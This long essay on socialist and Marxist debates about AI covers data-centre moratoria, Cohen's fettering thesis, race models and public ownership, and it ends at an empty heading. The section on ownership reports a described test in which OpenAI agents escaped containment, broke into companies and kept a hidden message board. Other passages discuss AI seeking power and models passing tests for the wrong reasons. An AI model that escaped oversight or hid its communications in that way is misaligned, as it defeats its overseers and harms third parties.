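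The bill would require union jobs at any data centre built after the moratorium, but that doesn't help an electrician who needs work now. National Nurses United has endorsed the bill, partly because hospitals use AI to override nurses' judgement and justify low staffing. The AAUP, a professors' union, supports it too. The AFL-CIO, the federation most of these unions belong to, avoided the question in June with a resolution demanding union labour on data centres and asking technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs.

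Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes the local protests as the working-class coalition the left has always dreamed of. Huber and Phillips instead look to trade unions, especially those of industrial workers, to change the economy. Following the unions doesn't settle whether to oppose the build-out, because the electricians and the nurses are both organised workers with reasonable fears for their jobs.

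### Catastrophic risk and the precautionary principle

Neither side's view of growth determines what it should think about catastrophic AI risk. Productivists value machines for giving people more power over their lives, so, like left accelerationists, they can oppose an AGI that nobody could control while still wanting nuclear power, asteroid mining and most kinds of AI. Phillips discussed AI risk in a 2026 article. An ecosocialist who believes superintelligence is impossible can campaign against data centres for wasting electricity without thinking they threaten human survival.

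If every data centre ran on clean power, recycled its water, employed union labour and lowered its neighbours' bills, most of the ecological case against data centres would disappear, but an AGI running inside one would be just as dangerous. And if the energy needed for each task keeps falling, a dangerous system might eventually run on very little electricity, so limits on data centres would do less to prevent it.

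Under the best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require the people who introduce a technology to show that it is safe. The moratorium bill takes this stronger approach by requiring approval before release.

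An ecosocialist who accepts either version of the precautionary principle and thinks superintelligence is unlikely but possible has a reason to oppose its development now, whatever its carbon footprint. The principle gives no such reason to someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible, because it applies only to threats that are at least plausible. Many ecosocialists set a low threshold for plausibility. Pröbsting counts nuclear power stations and genetically modified crops among the destructive forces, although scientists disagree far less about the safety of approved crops than about the dangers of AGI. Anyone who wants precaution for the crops but not for AGI has to explain why the threat from AGI is less plausible.

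Productivists tend to distrust precaution because delay also harms people. If AGI could cure cancer, millions of people would die for each year of waiting. This is a serious objection to applying the precautionary principle to every new technology, but it is weaker for irreversible dangers. A society that waited too long could not bring back the people who died in the meantime, but it could still build AGI later, which would be impossible after extinction. A productivist could therefore accept a narrow rule that stopped only systems whose developers could not show that people could correct them or shut them down. Such a rule would apply mainly to AI laboratories and would not affect most data centres.

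## Whether capitalism holds AI back or develops it too fast

A ban on AGI that nobody could correct or shut down would deliberately hold back a productive force. Marx blamed outdated property relations for holding back, or "fettering", such forces, yet AI companies hardly seem fettered when OpenAI's agents can double their success rate on some research tasks in seven months. Whether this speed counts against Marx depends on what he meant by fetters, and the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen (1941–2009) did more than anyone to distinguish the possible meanings.

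### Cohen's version of the theory

In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), Cohen restated historical materialism as a few testable claims. His development thesis is that the productive forces tend to grow throughout history. He measured this growth by how little labour it takes to meet the producers' basic physical needs. His primacy thesis is that the level of these forces explains which relations of production a society has.

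Marx also thought that relations of production speed up or slow down the productive forces, which seems to reverse the primacy thesis. Cohen's solution was functional explanation, which explains something by its effects. His usual example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022), was that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Cohen argued that capitalism likewise lasts because it helps the productive forces grow, and that it will give way when it stops helping. The political theorist Jon Elster objected that biologists can name the mechanism behind their explanation, whereas Cohen could not. Cohen replied that Darwin's account was already excellent before anyone understood genetics.

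Elster's objection matters more if a technology could kill everyone. Natural selection works because some birds fail while others survive to breed. If a single world economy builds an AGI it cannot control, there may be no better-adapted society left to replace it.

Cohen thought the productive forces grow for reasons that have little to do with capitalism. The philosopher Jonathan Hughes lists these reasons in *Development of the Productive Forces*: people live with scarcity, can invent better ways to produce, and are rational enough to use them. Ellen Meiksins Wood, a Marxist historian, replies in *Why Not Socialism?*, published in the London Review of Books, that technology has often improved but only capitalism makes constant improvement a condition of survival.

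If Cohen is right, a socialist society would be tempted by AGI too, since it would still have diseases to cure and dull work to avoid. Ending competition for profit would remove much of the pressure to build it if Wood is right. Both could be partly right, because scarcity explains why people want AGI, while competition explains why several companies are rushing to build it at the same time.

### Fettered development and fettered use

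Cohen returned to fettering in *History, Labour and Freedom* (1988) and set two tests for any account of it. The account had to make it plausible that capitalism would eventually fetter the productive forces and that people would then replace capitalism.

If fettering means that technology stops improving, the definition fails the first test, because Cohen saw no reason to think that progress under capitalism would stop. Fettering could also mean that technology improves more slowly than it would under another system. But revolutions are dangerous, and Cohen doubted that workers would start one against a capitalism that produced a new generation of computers every year just because they expected socialism to produce one every nine months.

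He therefore argued that capitalism fetters the use of technology, because it is good at creating advanced machines but bad at making full use of them. Computers put people out of work or make their jobs duller, he wrote, when the same computers could help a society rearrange work, leisure and education to everyone's benefit. People can resent this even while the technology improves quickly.

Cohen also discussed net fettering, which combines the two. Hughes defines used productive power as capacity multiplied by the proportion of it in use. Suppose private firms raise AI's capacity to 200 units and society makes good use of 40% of it, for 80 units of used power. A slower public system that reached 150 units but used 70% of them would give 105. Private ownership would then be a net fetter, even though private firms had built the more powerful AI.

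The claim that capitalism fetters AI's development is a poor description of 2026, but the claim that it fetters AI's use is more plausible. A company can use the same model to tutor children or to watch its staff, and it will choose whichever pays better. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick argues that AI could gradually corrode democracy by concentrating capital, even if it works as intended and nobody means any harm.

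However, AI companies are not leaving their chips idle, so the complaint has to be that they use them for the wrong things, which is hard to measure. G. A. Cohen suggested judging an economic system by the standard of living it makes possible. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen, in *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, replies that this is too vague, because it doesn't settle whether more work for more pay is an improvement, or whether a higher average makes up for a wider gap between rich and poor. If AI made most people richer but ruined illustrators, one Marxist could call that progress and another fettering, and they could not use the theory to settle their disagreement.

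### More output or less toil

The hours that machines save can become free time, as Marx hoped in the Fragment on Machines, or they can be used to produce more. G.A. Cohen claimed in 1978 that capitalism is biased towards more output. In his phrase, it "brings society to the threshold of abundance and locks the door". Chris Bertram explains in *G.A. Cohen on the output bias* (2024) that firms have to expand the exchange value at their disposal or face bankruptcy, and that a firm that gives its staff time off loses sales to one that doesn't.

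Suppose an AI agent lets a team of programmers finish the day's work by lunchtime. The employer could send everyone home, but a rival whose programmers stayed until six would release twice as many features. As recent evidence that technology has not made work easier, Bertram cites a large government-funded survey in which British workers reported working harder than at any time in the previous 25 years, with tighter deadlines and less say over how they did their jobs.

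Cohen called the bias only a tendency, and unions and governments have often resisted it. A legal limit on working hours need not put a firm at a disadvantage if its rivals have to obey it too. Cohen also attributed the bias mostly to market competition, so worker-owned firms would share it.

Cohen was writing about toil, but similar reasoning applies to safety. If a laboratory finds a way to train its models with half the computing power, it can spend the savings on testing the next model or on making it more capable. Customers will notice greater capability straight away but may never notice that a test prevented a rare disaster.

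### What competition does to a well-meaning owner

Marx explained more directly why firms behave like this. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he wrote that the damage employers did to their workers' health did not depend on whether the employers were good or bad people. Competition imposes the system's requirements on each capitalist as "external coercive laws", and an owner who ignores them loses business to one who doesn't.

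His example was an 1863 petition in which twenty-six large pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood's, asked for a law to limit child labour. They said they deplored the practice, but competition from other manufacturers prevented them from ending it by agreement among themselves.

This gives the left another way to understand executives who warn that AI could destroy the world and build it anyway. Like the pottery owners, they may sincerely want everyone to slow down but refuse to slow down alone, without lying or being indifferent. An executive can also use this argument as an excuse. The pottery owners asked for a law, and a good test of an AI company's sincerity is whether it asks legislators to pass a real bill when one is before them.

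Marx's account fits AI imperfectly. In the potteries, workers suffered most of the harm, and Marx compared employers to speculators who expect a crash but hope it will hit somebody else. An AI catastrophe could kill the owners of AI companies and their children, which should make the owners more careful. The largest AI companies are also under less financial pressure than the potteries were. Google could survive in second place for years, so competition explains its haste less well than it explains the haste of a start-up that needs new investors every year.

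### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analysed this kind of pressure mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The paper doesn't mention capitalism, and its competing teams could be companies, universities or governments.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, it values a rival's success no more than a disaster.

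Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to a rival, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut adds a risk of disaster of *ε*, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

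More teams make this probability higher, since each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. More enmity also makes it higher, because losing hurts more. The paper gives similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* set at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
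|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

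More teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

Nobody knows the real values of *µ* and *e*, so the percentages are not forecasts. A participant in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that developers need some safety for their systems to work at all. This is true of everyday reliability, since nobody will pay for an agent that deletes their files, but less true of a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape control.

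A Marxist can add that capitalism raises *e*, because a company whose rival builds AGI first might go bankrupt. But many socialists want governments to break up the big technology companies, and in the model, more competitors would mean more danger in most cases. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams instead. A merger could make a race safer while giving even more power to a few owners, so socialists would have to decide which danger worried them more or put the merged laboratory under public control.

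### Two developers and a prize

A simpler example shows how two developers can both race even though each would prefer that neither did. The first to build AGI wins a prize worth 100. If they work at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, but a fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. A fast winner has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful winner has a 5% chance. Suppose for now that both developers value a catastrophe at zero, the same as losing.

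A fast developer facing a careful one wins 80% of the time and avoids catastrophe in 80% of those cases, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64. The other payoffs work the same way:

| One developer's choice | Its payoff if the rival is careful | Its payoff if the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 47.5 | 19 |
| Fast | 64 | 40 |

Each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 40 each, although both would have got 47.5 by being careful. Elster called this kind of result suboptimality, one of two kinds of social contradiction he credited Marx with being the first to study. The other, counterfinality, arises when people act on beliefs about one another that cannot all be true. In Elster's example, every capitalist cuts wages to protect profits, as if the others would keep paying the old wages, and profits fall because workers can afford less.

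The developers might also care about the catastrophe itself, so that each loses a further amount *D* if it happens, whoever causes it. The probability of catastrophe is 5% if both are careful, 17% if one is fast and 20% if both are. Against a careful rival, a fast developer gains an extra 16.5 but raises the risk by 12 percentage points, so being careful is better when *D* exceeds 137.5. Against a fast rival, it gains an extra 21 and raises the risk by only 3 points, because the rival is already creating most of the danger, so being careful is better only when *D* exceeds 700.

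When *D* is between 137.5 and 700, each developer does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do. At *D* = 400, two careful developers expect 27.5 each, while two fast ones expect −40 each and would be better off if neither had started. They may race anyway if they don't trust each other. Convincing them that AGI is dangerous therefore could fail to slow them down, but inspections that let each check on the other might work.

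Economists reach the same result through externalities, costs that fall on people who had no part in a decision. A developer weighs its own gain against its own loss, but most of the people who would die in a catastrophe own no shares in the company. The standard remedy, which the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, is to tax the harmful activity. Even if *D* is zero, a charge of more than 21 for racing would make both developers careful, and each would then expect 47.5 instead of 40. Making a company pay damages afterwards would not work, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe and the courts might not survive to order payment.

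None of this requires a theory of class or surplus value, but Marxists can add a reason to expect governments to set the charge too low. The companies that would pay it have the money to lobby against it.

### What is left of the fettering thesis

Fast AI development refutes the fettering thesis only if fettering means slow development. Even on that definition, a Marxist could reply that AI is only one industry and that capitalism holds others back. But if the danger is that companies are building AGI too quickly, the promise that socialism would build it faster is no longer an argument for socialism.

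Cohen's claim about use still holds, because he expected capitalism to create technology quickly and use it badly. But this claim is about people benefiting too little from their machines, whereas an uncontrollable AGI would be dangerous however fairly people shared its benefits.

Marxists could instead amend the thesis by treating safety as a productive force that capitalism fetters. Hughes argues this way about ecology. He points out that engineers may want a machine to be faster, cheaper or less polluting, and that progress on any of these counts as technological development. He concludes that if an economic system lets technology grow but blocks the improvements that would limit its damage, the system becomes a fetter once the damage gives people enough reason to replace it. The productive forces include knowledge and skills, so they would include knowing how to keep an AI under control.

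The amendment is reasonable, but safety research may also lag because it is difficult. A laboratory can improve a model's coding by letting it fail thousands of times, but it can't learn to prevent extinction by trial and error. To show that capitalism is the fetter, a Marxist would have to show that another system would do better at the same problem. One sign that competition is to blame would be that companies fund research that prevents embarrassing failures in their own products but neglect research that mostly benefits others.

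Almost any complaint about capitalism could also be restated as a claim that it fetters some productive force, which would make the theory impossible to refute. Hughes has in mind damage that people can see, such as a polluted river, but if an AGI catastrophe came without warning, people would have to act on a risk they had only heard about. That makes Cohen's second test harder to pass.

Cohen's theory also assumes that someone will be able to replace relations that have become fetters. Andrew Levine and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright object in *Rationality and Class Struggle* that the growth of the productive forces may give a class an interest in change without the capacity to bring it about. In *What Is Living and What Is Dead in the Marxist Theory* (2011), the sociologist Vivek Chibber finds that two attempts to repair Cohen's theory become plausible only by turning it into a theory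 of class struggle, whose outcome nobody can guarantee. Marx's account of competition doesn't need such a guarantee, and it explains the AI race better than the fettering thesis does.

### The emergency brake

Marx had called revolutions the locomotives of history. Walter Benjamin (1892–1940), a German critic and philosopher, suggested in notes for his last essay, "On the Concept of History", written in 1940, that they might instead be humanity, as the train's passengers, reaching for the emergency brake. In the essay itself, he blamed Germany's Social Democrats for believing that technical progress was carrying the workers towards socialism, a belief he thought had weakened them before Hitler took power.

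Benjamin had made a similar argument about dangerous technology in *One-Way Street* (1928). He wrote, "Before the spark reaches the dynamite, the lighted fuse must be cut." He argued that everything would be lost if the workers did not overthrow the bourgeoisie by a certain point in economic and technical development, and he saw inflation and poison gas as signs that this point was near.

Benjamin's image of revolution as an emergency brake fits the fear of AGI far better than the 1859 Preface does, since a socialist could take the Preface to mean that capitalism has to finish AGI first. Benjamin gives socialists a reason to intervene earlier, because the next productive force might kill everyone. A Marxist who agrees with him has to give up confidence that history is heading somewhere good, but can keep Marx's explanation of why capitalists don't slow down.

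The image does not help anyone decide when to brake. Poison gas did not destroy humanity, and stopping the chemical industry in 1928 would also have prevented the development of many medicines and fertilisers. The case for braking AGI needs a separate argument that AGI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

Benjamin also meant the revolution itself was the brake. If AGI may arrive within a few years, socialists who wait for a revolution to stop it will probably wait too long. The Staffordshire pottery owners got their law in 1864, from a Parliament that hardly any workers could vote for. The law applied to every pottery in Britain but none abroad, and a national law on AGI would have the same gap.

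## Whether common ownership would make AI safer

A law or a tax changes what is profitable for AI companies but leaves their owners in place. Many socialists would rather bring the companies into common ownership. They argue that private profit and competition make the companies reckless, and that common ownership would end this.

*If Anybody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, from the British Trotskyist group Workers Power, argues that making AI safe requires common ownership. It reviews a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think that everyone will die if any group builds a superintelligence with today's methods. The reviewer accepts the danger but rejects their remedy, a treaty that states would enforce by attacking data centres if necessary. The reviewer considers alignment, the technical problem of making an AI pursue what its makers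 intend, insoluble while "capitalists and the profit motive maintain a monopoly on AI", and wants workers and users to take over the laboratories without compensating their owners. A writer for the Communist Party of Australia (Marxist-Leninist) mentions that superintelligence might end humanity and, two sentences later, names socialist revolution as the only solution.

For this inference to work, three things have to be true:

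1. Private owners' incentives cause most of the danger.
2. Public owners would have better incentives.
3. Better incentives would be enough to make AI safe.

### How much of the danger comes from the owners

The reviewer attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares the view that profit prevents alignment, but the warning quoted from their book covers "any company or group, anywhere on the planet". Their reasons are mostly technical problems that would arise whoever paid for the computers. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, rather than designing its behaviour directly, and they cannot determine its goals from those numbers. They would also have only one chance to align a superintelligence.

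Governments paid for decades of research on AI that people wrote by hand, including Japan's Fifth Generation project in the 1980s, and nobody got it to do what trained models do now. This counts against a reply a socialist could make, that developers chose a method they don't understand because of profit. A socialist laboratory that wanted AGI would also have to choose between using such a method and doing without AGI, though it might find doing without easier than a company would.

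Ownership has more to do with how much AI companies rush than with technical failures. An essay on the news site Common Dreams describes a test in which OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into several companies. They left more than 100,000 messages for one another on a hidden message board. The agents were pursuing a task by means nobody had foreseen, which is a technical failure, but OpenAI may have failed to notice partly because it was rushing for commercial reasons. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) recommends taxing AI companies, enforcing antitrust law and making the companies pay their environmental costs, but it presents these reforms as remedies for capitalism in general, not for AI specifically.

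Incentives could therefore account for much, but not all, of the risk. In the earlier example of two developers, the chance of catastrophe fell from 20% to 5% when both were careful.

### Whether the public would be a more careful owner

The best argument for public ownership is that the public would both receive the profits and suffer the harm, while a private owner mostly gets the profits. A government that counted its citizens' losses wouldn't have to be especially wise to do better.

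In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders proposes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, and the government would get half the seats on each board and could block harmful decisions. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he said the board seats mattered more than the $1,000 a year his office thinks the fund could pay each American.

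However, the payments could make the government reluctant to use its seats, because stopping a profitable but dangerous model would shrink voters' cheques. Sanders and Schneier (2026) make this objection in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (the first author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator). They point out that Norway's public stakes in oil companies did not make them greener, while the government's dependence on the companies held back its climate policy. The senator cites the same Norwegian fund as a model for sharing wealth, and it can be a good one while still being a bad model for restraint.

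Some executives like the idea of public shares, which should make socialists suspicious. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, report that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders he also wanted the public to have equity, though not 50%. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* predicts that a deal between Trump and Altman would more likely produce nonvoting shares. The government would then have a reason to want AI companies to grow but no power to stop them, which would be worse for safety than owning no shares.

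Socialists also disagree about the plan, as three 2026 Jacobin articles show. In *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence*, Dustin Guastella defends it and adds that any bailout of the industry should mean public ownership. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* replies that companies build AI to make labour cheaper and that a new shareholder would not change this. *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* points out that state control would currently mean control by the Trump administration.

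### The Soviet record

The Soviet Union ran dangerous technologies without private shareholders for decades, and three of its accidents are particularly relevant.

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium works near Kyshtym, in the Urals. Its cooling had failed and nobody had repaired it. Engineers had built the works in a hurry to catch up with the American atomic bomb. Fallout spread over an area where about 270,000 people lived, and the authorities moved roughly 10,000 of them, some more than a year later. No reliable death toll exists, partly because the Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev had already described it in 1976.

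In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. In a 1994 *Science* paper, Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip that began at a military laboratory and followed the direction of the wind on 2 April. The team counted at least 66 deaths and estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat, later wrote that one shift had removed a clogged air filter and the next had started work without replacing it.

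At Chernobyl in April 1986, operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. They had let the reactor become unstable. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a design flaw caused the control rods to briefly strengthen the reaction, and the reactor exploded. The designers had known of the flaw since 1983 but had neither fixed it nor made sure operators understood it. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout. About 30 people died within months. A United Nations-backed group estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die of radiation, and Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues predicted about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065.

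Private owners have done at least as badly. In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, controlled by the American company Union Carbide. The plant was losing money, and its managers had shut down the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable. Two other safety systems were also out of action. The Indian government has counted more than 5,000 deaths, and Amnesty International puts the total above 20,000. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had been publishing warnings since 1982. State-controlled Indian institutions owned a minority of the shares, but this did not prevent the disaster.

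Four disasters cannot show which system is safer, especially when people remember them because they were so severe. A fair comparison would need to count how many hazardous plants each system ran and how many accidents it hid. The four do show that recklessness can occur in an economy that has abolished private profit. Bhopal supports the weaker claim that profit can cause recklessness.

Democratic socialists will answer that Soviet citizens controlled nothing, so the Soviet record is evidence only against state ownership without democracy. This reply is fair, but it implies that safety depends on a free press, independent inspectors and workers who can refuse orders, and a society can have some of these without common ownership.

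### Races without private firms

The state was preparing for war with other states at Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk, and the same pressure could drive public AI laboratories. Suppose that racing to AGI would bring the United States $100 billion but cause an expected loss of $1,000 billion, spread evenly over the world's population. About 4% of that population is American, so Americans would bear $40 billion of the loss. A government that owned every American laboratory and cared about every American, but not about foreigners, would still race, leaving the world an expected $900 billion worse off.

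Stopping alone would save even less if another country were going to race anyway. The Workers Power reviewer recognises that both profit and rivalry between great powers drive the race, yet proposes to expropriate companies without explaining what one socialist country should do while others continue. A world revolution would solve this problem, but it would have to happen nearly everywhere before anyone built the dangerous system.

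Zhang (2026) writes in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* that Washington and Beijing are both considering stakes in their leading AI companies. Governments can also take control without buying stakes. *Soft Nationalization* uses its title to mean a gradual increase in government control over AI laboratories through many separate policies. A government could use either kind of control to slow AI development, but one that fears falling behind would probably accelerate it.

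### China's rules and China's companies

A standards committee and a computer emergency centre under China's internet regulator released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. The framework does not rule out sudden leaps in which AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, with "risks of vying with humanity for control" (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). It also says, in Marxist terms, that AI is changing "the forces and relations of production" and weakening the value of labour.

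*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes proposals for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and for developers to install circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Such controls are sensible but may not prevent a disaster, since the operators at Chernobyl also had a shutdown button. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the framework grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious.

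The framework is not binding, though Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. Concern about political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could escape control but ranks this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely soon. The Chinese government has recognised the danger but has not decided to slow down for it, and Sheehan and Singer judge that it still gives development more weight than risk.

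Observers disagree about how far the Chinese state controls the country's AI companies. Schneier on Security's *Build AI by the People, for the People* describes the giants as "ostensibly private but widely understood to be an extension of the state". Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, examined company constitutions and procurement contracts and found looser control. The state usually holds a minority stake and influences companies through board seats and preferred shares, while founders run the business and local governments steer it with subsidies.

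State involvement has grown since then. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026), published in China Daily, reports that government funds and the state telecoms company China Mobile have bought into Moonshot AI, and that a state semiconductor fund was in talks to lead a $7 billion investment in DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) adds that planners told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without permission. A researcher quoted in China Daily says the purpose is technological self-sufficiency. That goal gives China a reason to compete harder with the United States, so greater state ownership may do little for safety.

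### Ownership and alignment

A public laboratory would have advantages in working on alignment. It could publish its failures, delay a release without frightening investors and pay for research that mostly benefited others. It would still have to solve the alignment problem, and it might not know whether it had, since a model can behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. *The Left Should Start Taking AI Capabilities Seriously* says that a misaligned AI under democratic government would still be quite bad.

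Solving alignment would not settle who benefits from AI. The Common Dreams essay asks "aligned with whom?" because an AI that perfectly obeyed a dictator or an army could be terrible for everyone else. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes political requirements that Chinese authorities have built into technical standards for generative AI, and a model that met those requirements would be doing what its makers intended.

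Ownership matters most if alignment succeeds, because the AI will then do what its owners want. A democratic owner would still have to choose its goals, as the planners of a socialist economy would. If alignment fails, the owners' wishes will have little effect on what the AI does, and ownership matters mainly because it affects whether somebody stops the project beforehand.

### What the proposals would change

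Full nationalisation goes further than Sanders's half share. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* suggests turning the two companies into government agencies if investors abandon them. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) instead proposes purpose trusts, which would hold AI companies and put a variety of public purposes ahead of profit.

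Nathan Sanders and Schneier would leave the companies in private hands but tax their energy use, regulate them and build public models to compete with them. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that public researchers trained on a public supercomputer. It is far more transparent than the leading commercial models but much less capable. Public computers could also give safety researchers access that they now have to ask companies for.

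*Don't Just Nationalize AI* summarises Cecilia Rikap's argument that American nationalisation of AI is a "nationalist trap", because people everywhere supplied the data. She wants international democratic control.

| Proposal | Part of the risk it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Half public ownership | Misuse by private owners, and lost income if AI replaces workers | A government that profits from growth |
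| Full nationalisation | The race between companies in one country | Misuse by the state, and races between states |
| Purpose trusts | Pressure from shareholders | Possible races between trusts |
| Public models and computers | Dependence on a few companies, and some neglect of safety research | Private laboratories working as fast as before |
| Workers' vetoes | Misuse at work, and dangers that staff notice first | Dangers that staff cannot see or have reasons to ignore |
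| An international body | Races between states, and loss of control if it can stop dangerous training | States that refuse to join or that cheat |

Workers need to understand the risks to use a veto well, and Chernobyl's operators had not been told about their reactor's design flaws. Many employees of AI companies also own shares in them, which gives them a financial reason not to use a veto. A veto for staff alone would also leave out most of the people at risk. *Don't Just Nationalize AI* would start with everyone AI affects, including workers whose jobs it threatens, which is fairer but makes it harder to decide who gets a vote.

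Only an international body directly addresses the race between states, and it is the hardest to create. *AI Safety in China #23* quotes Michael Kratsios, a White House official, telling a UN Security Council meeting that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but a forum for cooperation might not have the power to stop anyone.

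Inspection would be essential. The Soviet Union had already joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons when anthrax escaped in Sverdlovsk, but the treaty provided for no routine inspections. Large AI projects should be easier to find than a gram of spores, because they need huge data centres and chips from a few suppliers. The Common Dreams essay proposes using this dependence now to license the largest training runs and to require developers to prove that they can control a system before they build it. *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports a bill with a similar aim. Governments could adopt either measure without a change of ownership, and they should apply both to their own laboratories as strictly as to anyone else's.

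## What workers lose when their labour is no longer needed

AI companies will lobby against licences and inspections, so someone has to press governments to impose them. Workers could often apply this kind of pressure in the past because factories, railways and armies needed them. If machines can do their work, they may lose the power to defend what they have already won, let alone win limits on AI.

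The leverage argument runs like this:

1. Workers won many of their rights because employers and states needed their labour.
2. AI that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people ends that need.
3. Strikes then do little damage.
4. Employers and governments can take back what they conceded.

The second step requires Replacement AI, not just AGI.

### Two kinds of power

In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000) distinguished two kinds of workers' power. Structural power comes simply from workers' place in the economy, while associational power comes from organising in unions, parties and other collective bodies. Dockers have structural power even before they form a union, because ships have to wait when dockers stop work, but a club of retired dockers has only associational power.

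Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) divides structural power further. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when their skills are scarce, unemployment is low or they can live without a wage. They have workplace bargaining power when stopping one part of production stops much of the rest. Car factories are the classic case. Selwyn's *Workers' power under global capitalism* (2007) describes how these factories assemble parts almost as soon as the workshops make them, so a few strikers in one workshop can halt the whole plant. Brazilian car workers faced high unemployment and, until 1985, a dictatorship, yet real industrial wages in São Paulo rose by about 10% a year from 1985 to 1989.

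Employers sometimes gain from strong unions too. Erik Olin Wright argued that employers do best when workers are disorganised and lose out as unions grow, but that beyond some point stronger unions start to help them, for instance by organising training or persuading members to accept new machines in return for secure jobs. If AI replaced all their workers, employers would no longer need this help and so would have no reason to bargain with unions willingly, and unions would no longer be able to threaten them.

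### How workers won the vote

The history of the vote partly supports the first step. In April 1893 Belgium's parliament rejected votes for all men, and the workers' party called a general strike. Within about a week parliament gave all men the vote, but it gave extra votes to men with property or education. Belgian socialists struck again for equal votes in 1902 and lost.

Silver finds that wars between the great powers also strengthened workers, because governments depended on them in arms factories and at the front and expanded their rights to keep their loyalty. In 1918 Britain extended the vote to nearly all men over 21, after many had fought without having the vote. But the same law excluded women under 30, including many who had made shells during the war.

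New Zealand's women won the vote in the same year as the Belgian strike, after nearly 32,000 of them signed a petition. They hadn't threatened to stop production, and no war made the government depend on them. So governments sometimes extend rights for other reasons, including conviction and party advantage. The leverage argument can still hold, because it requires only that rights are less secure when nobody powerful needs the people who hold them.

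### What a strike costs

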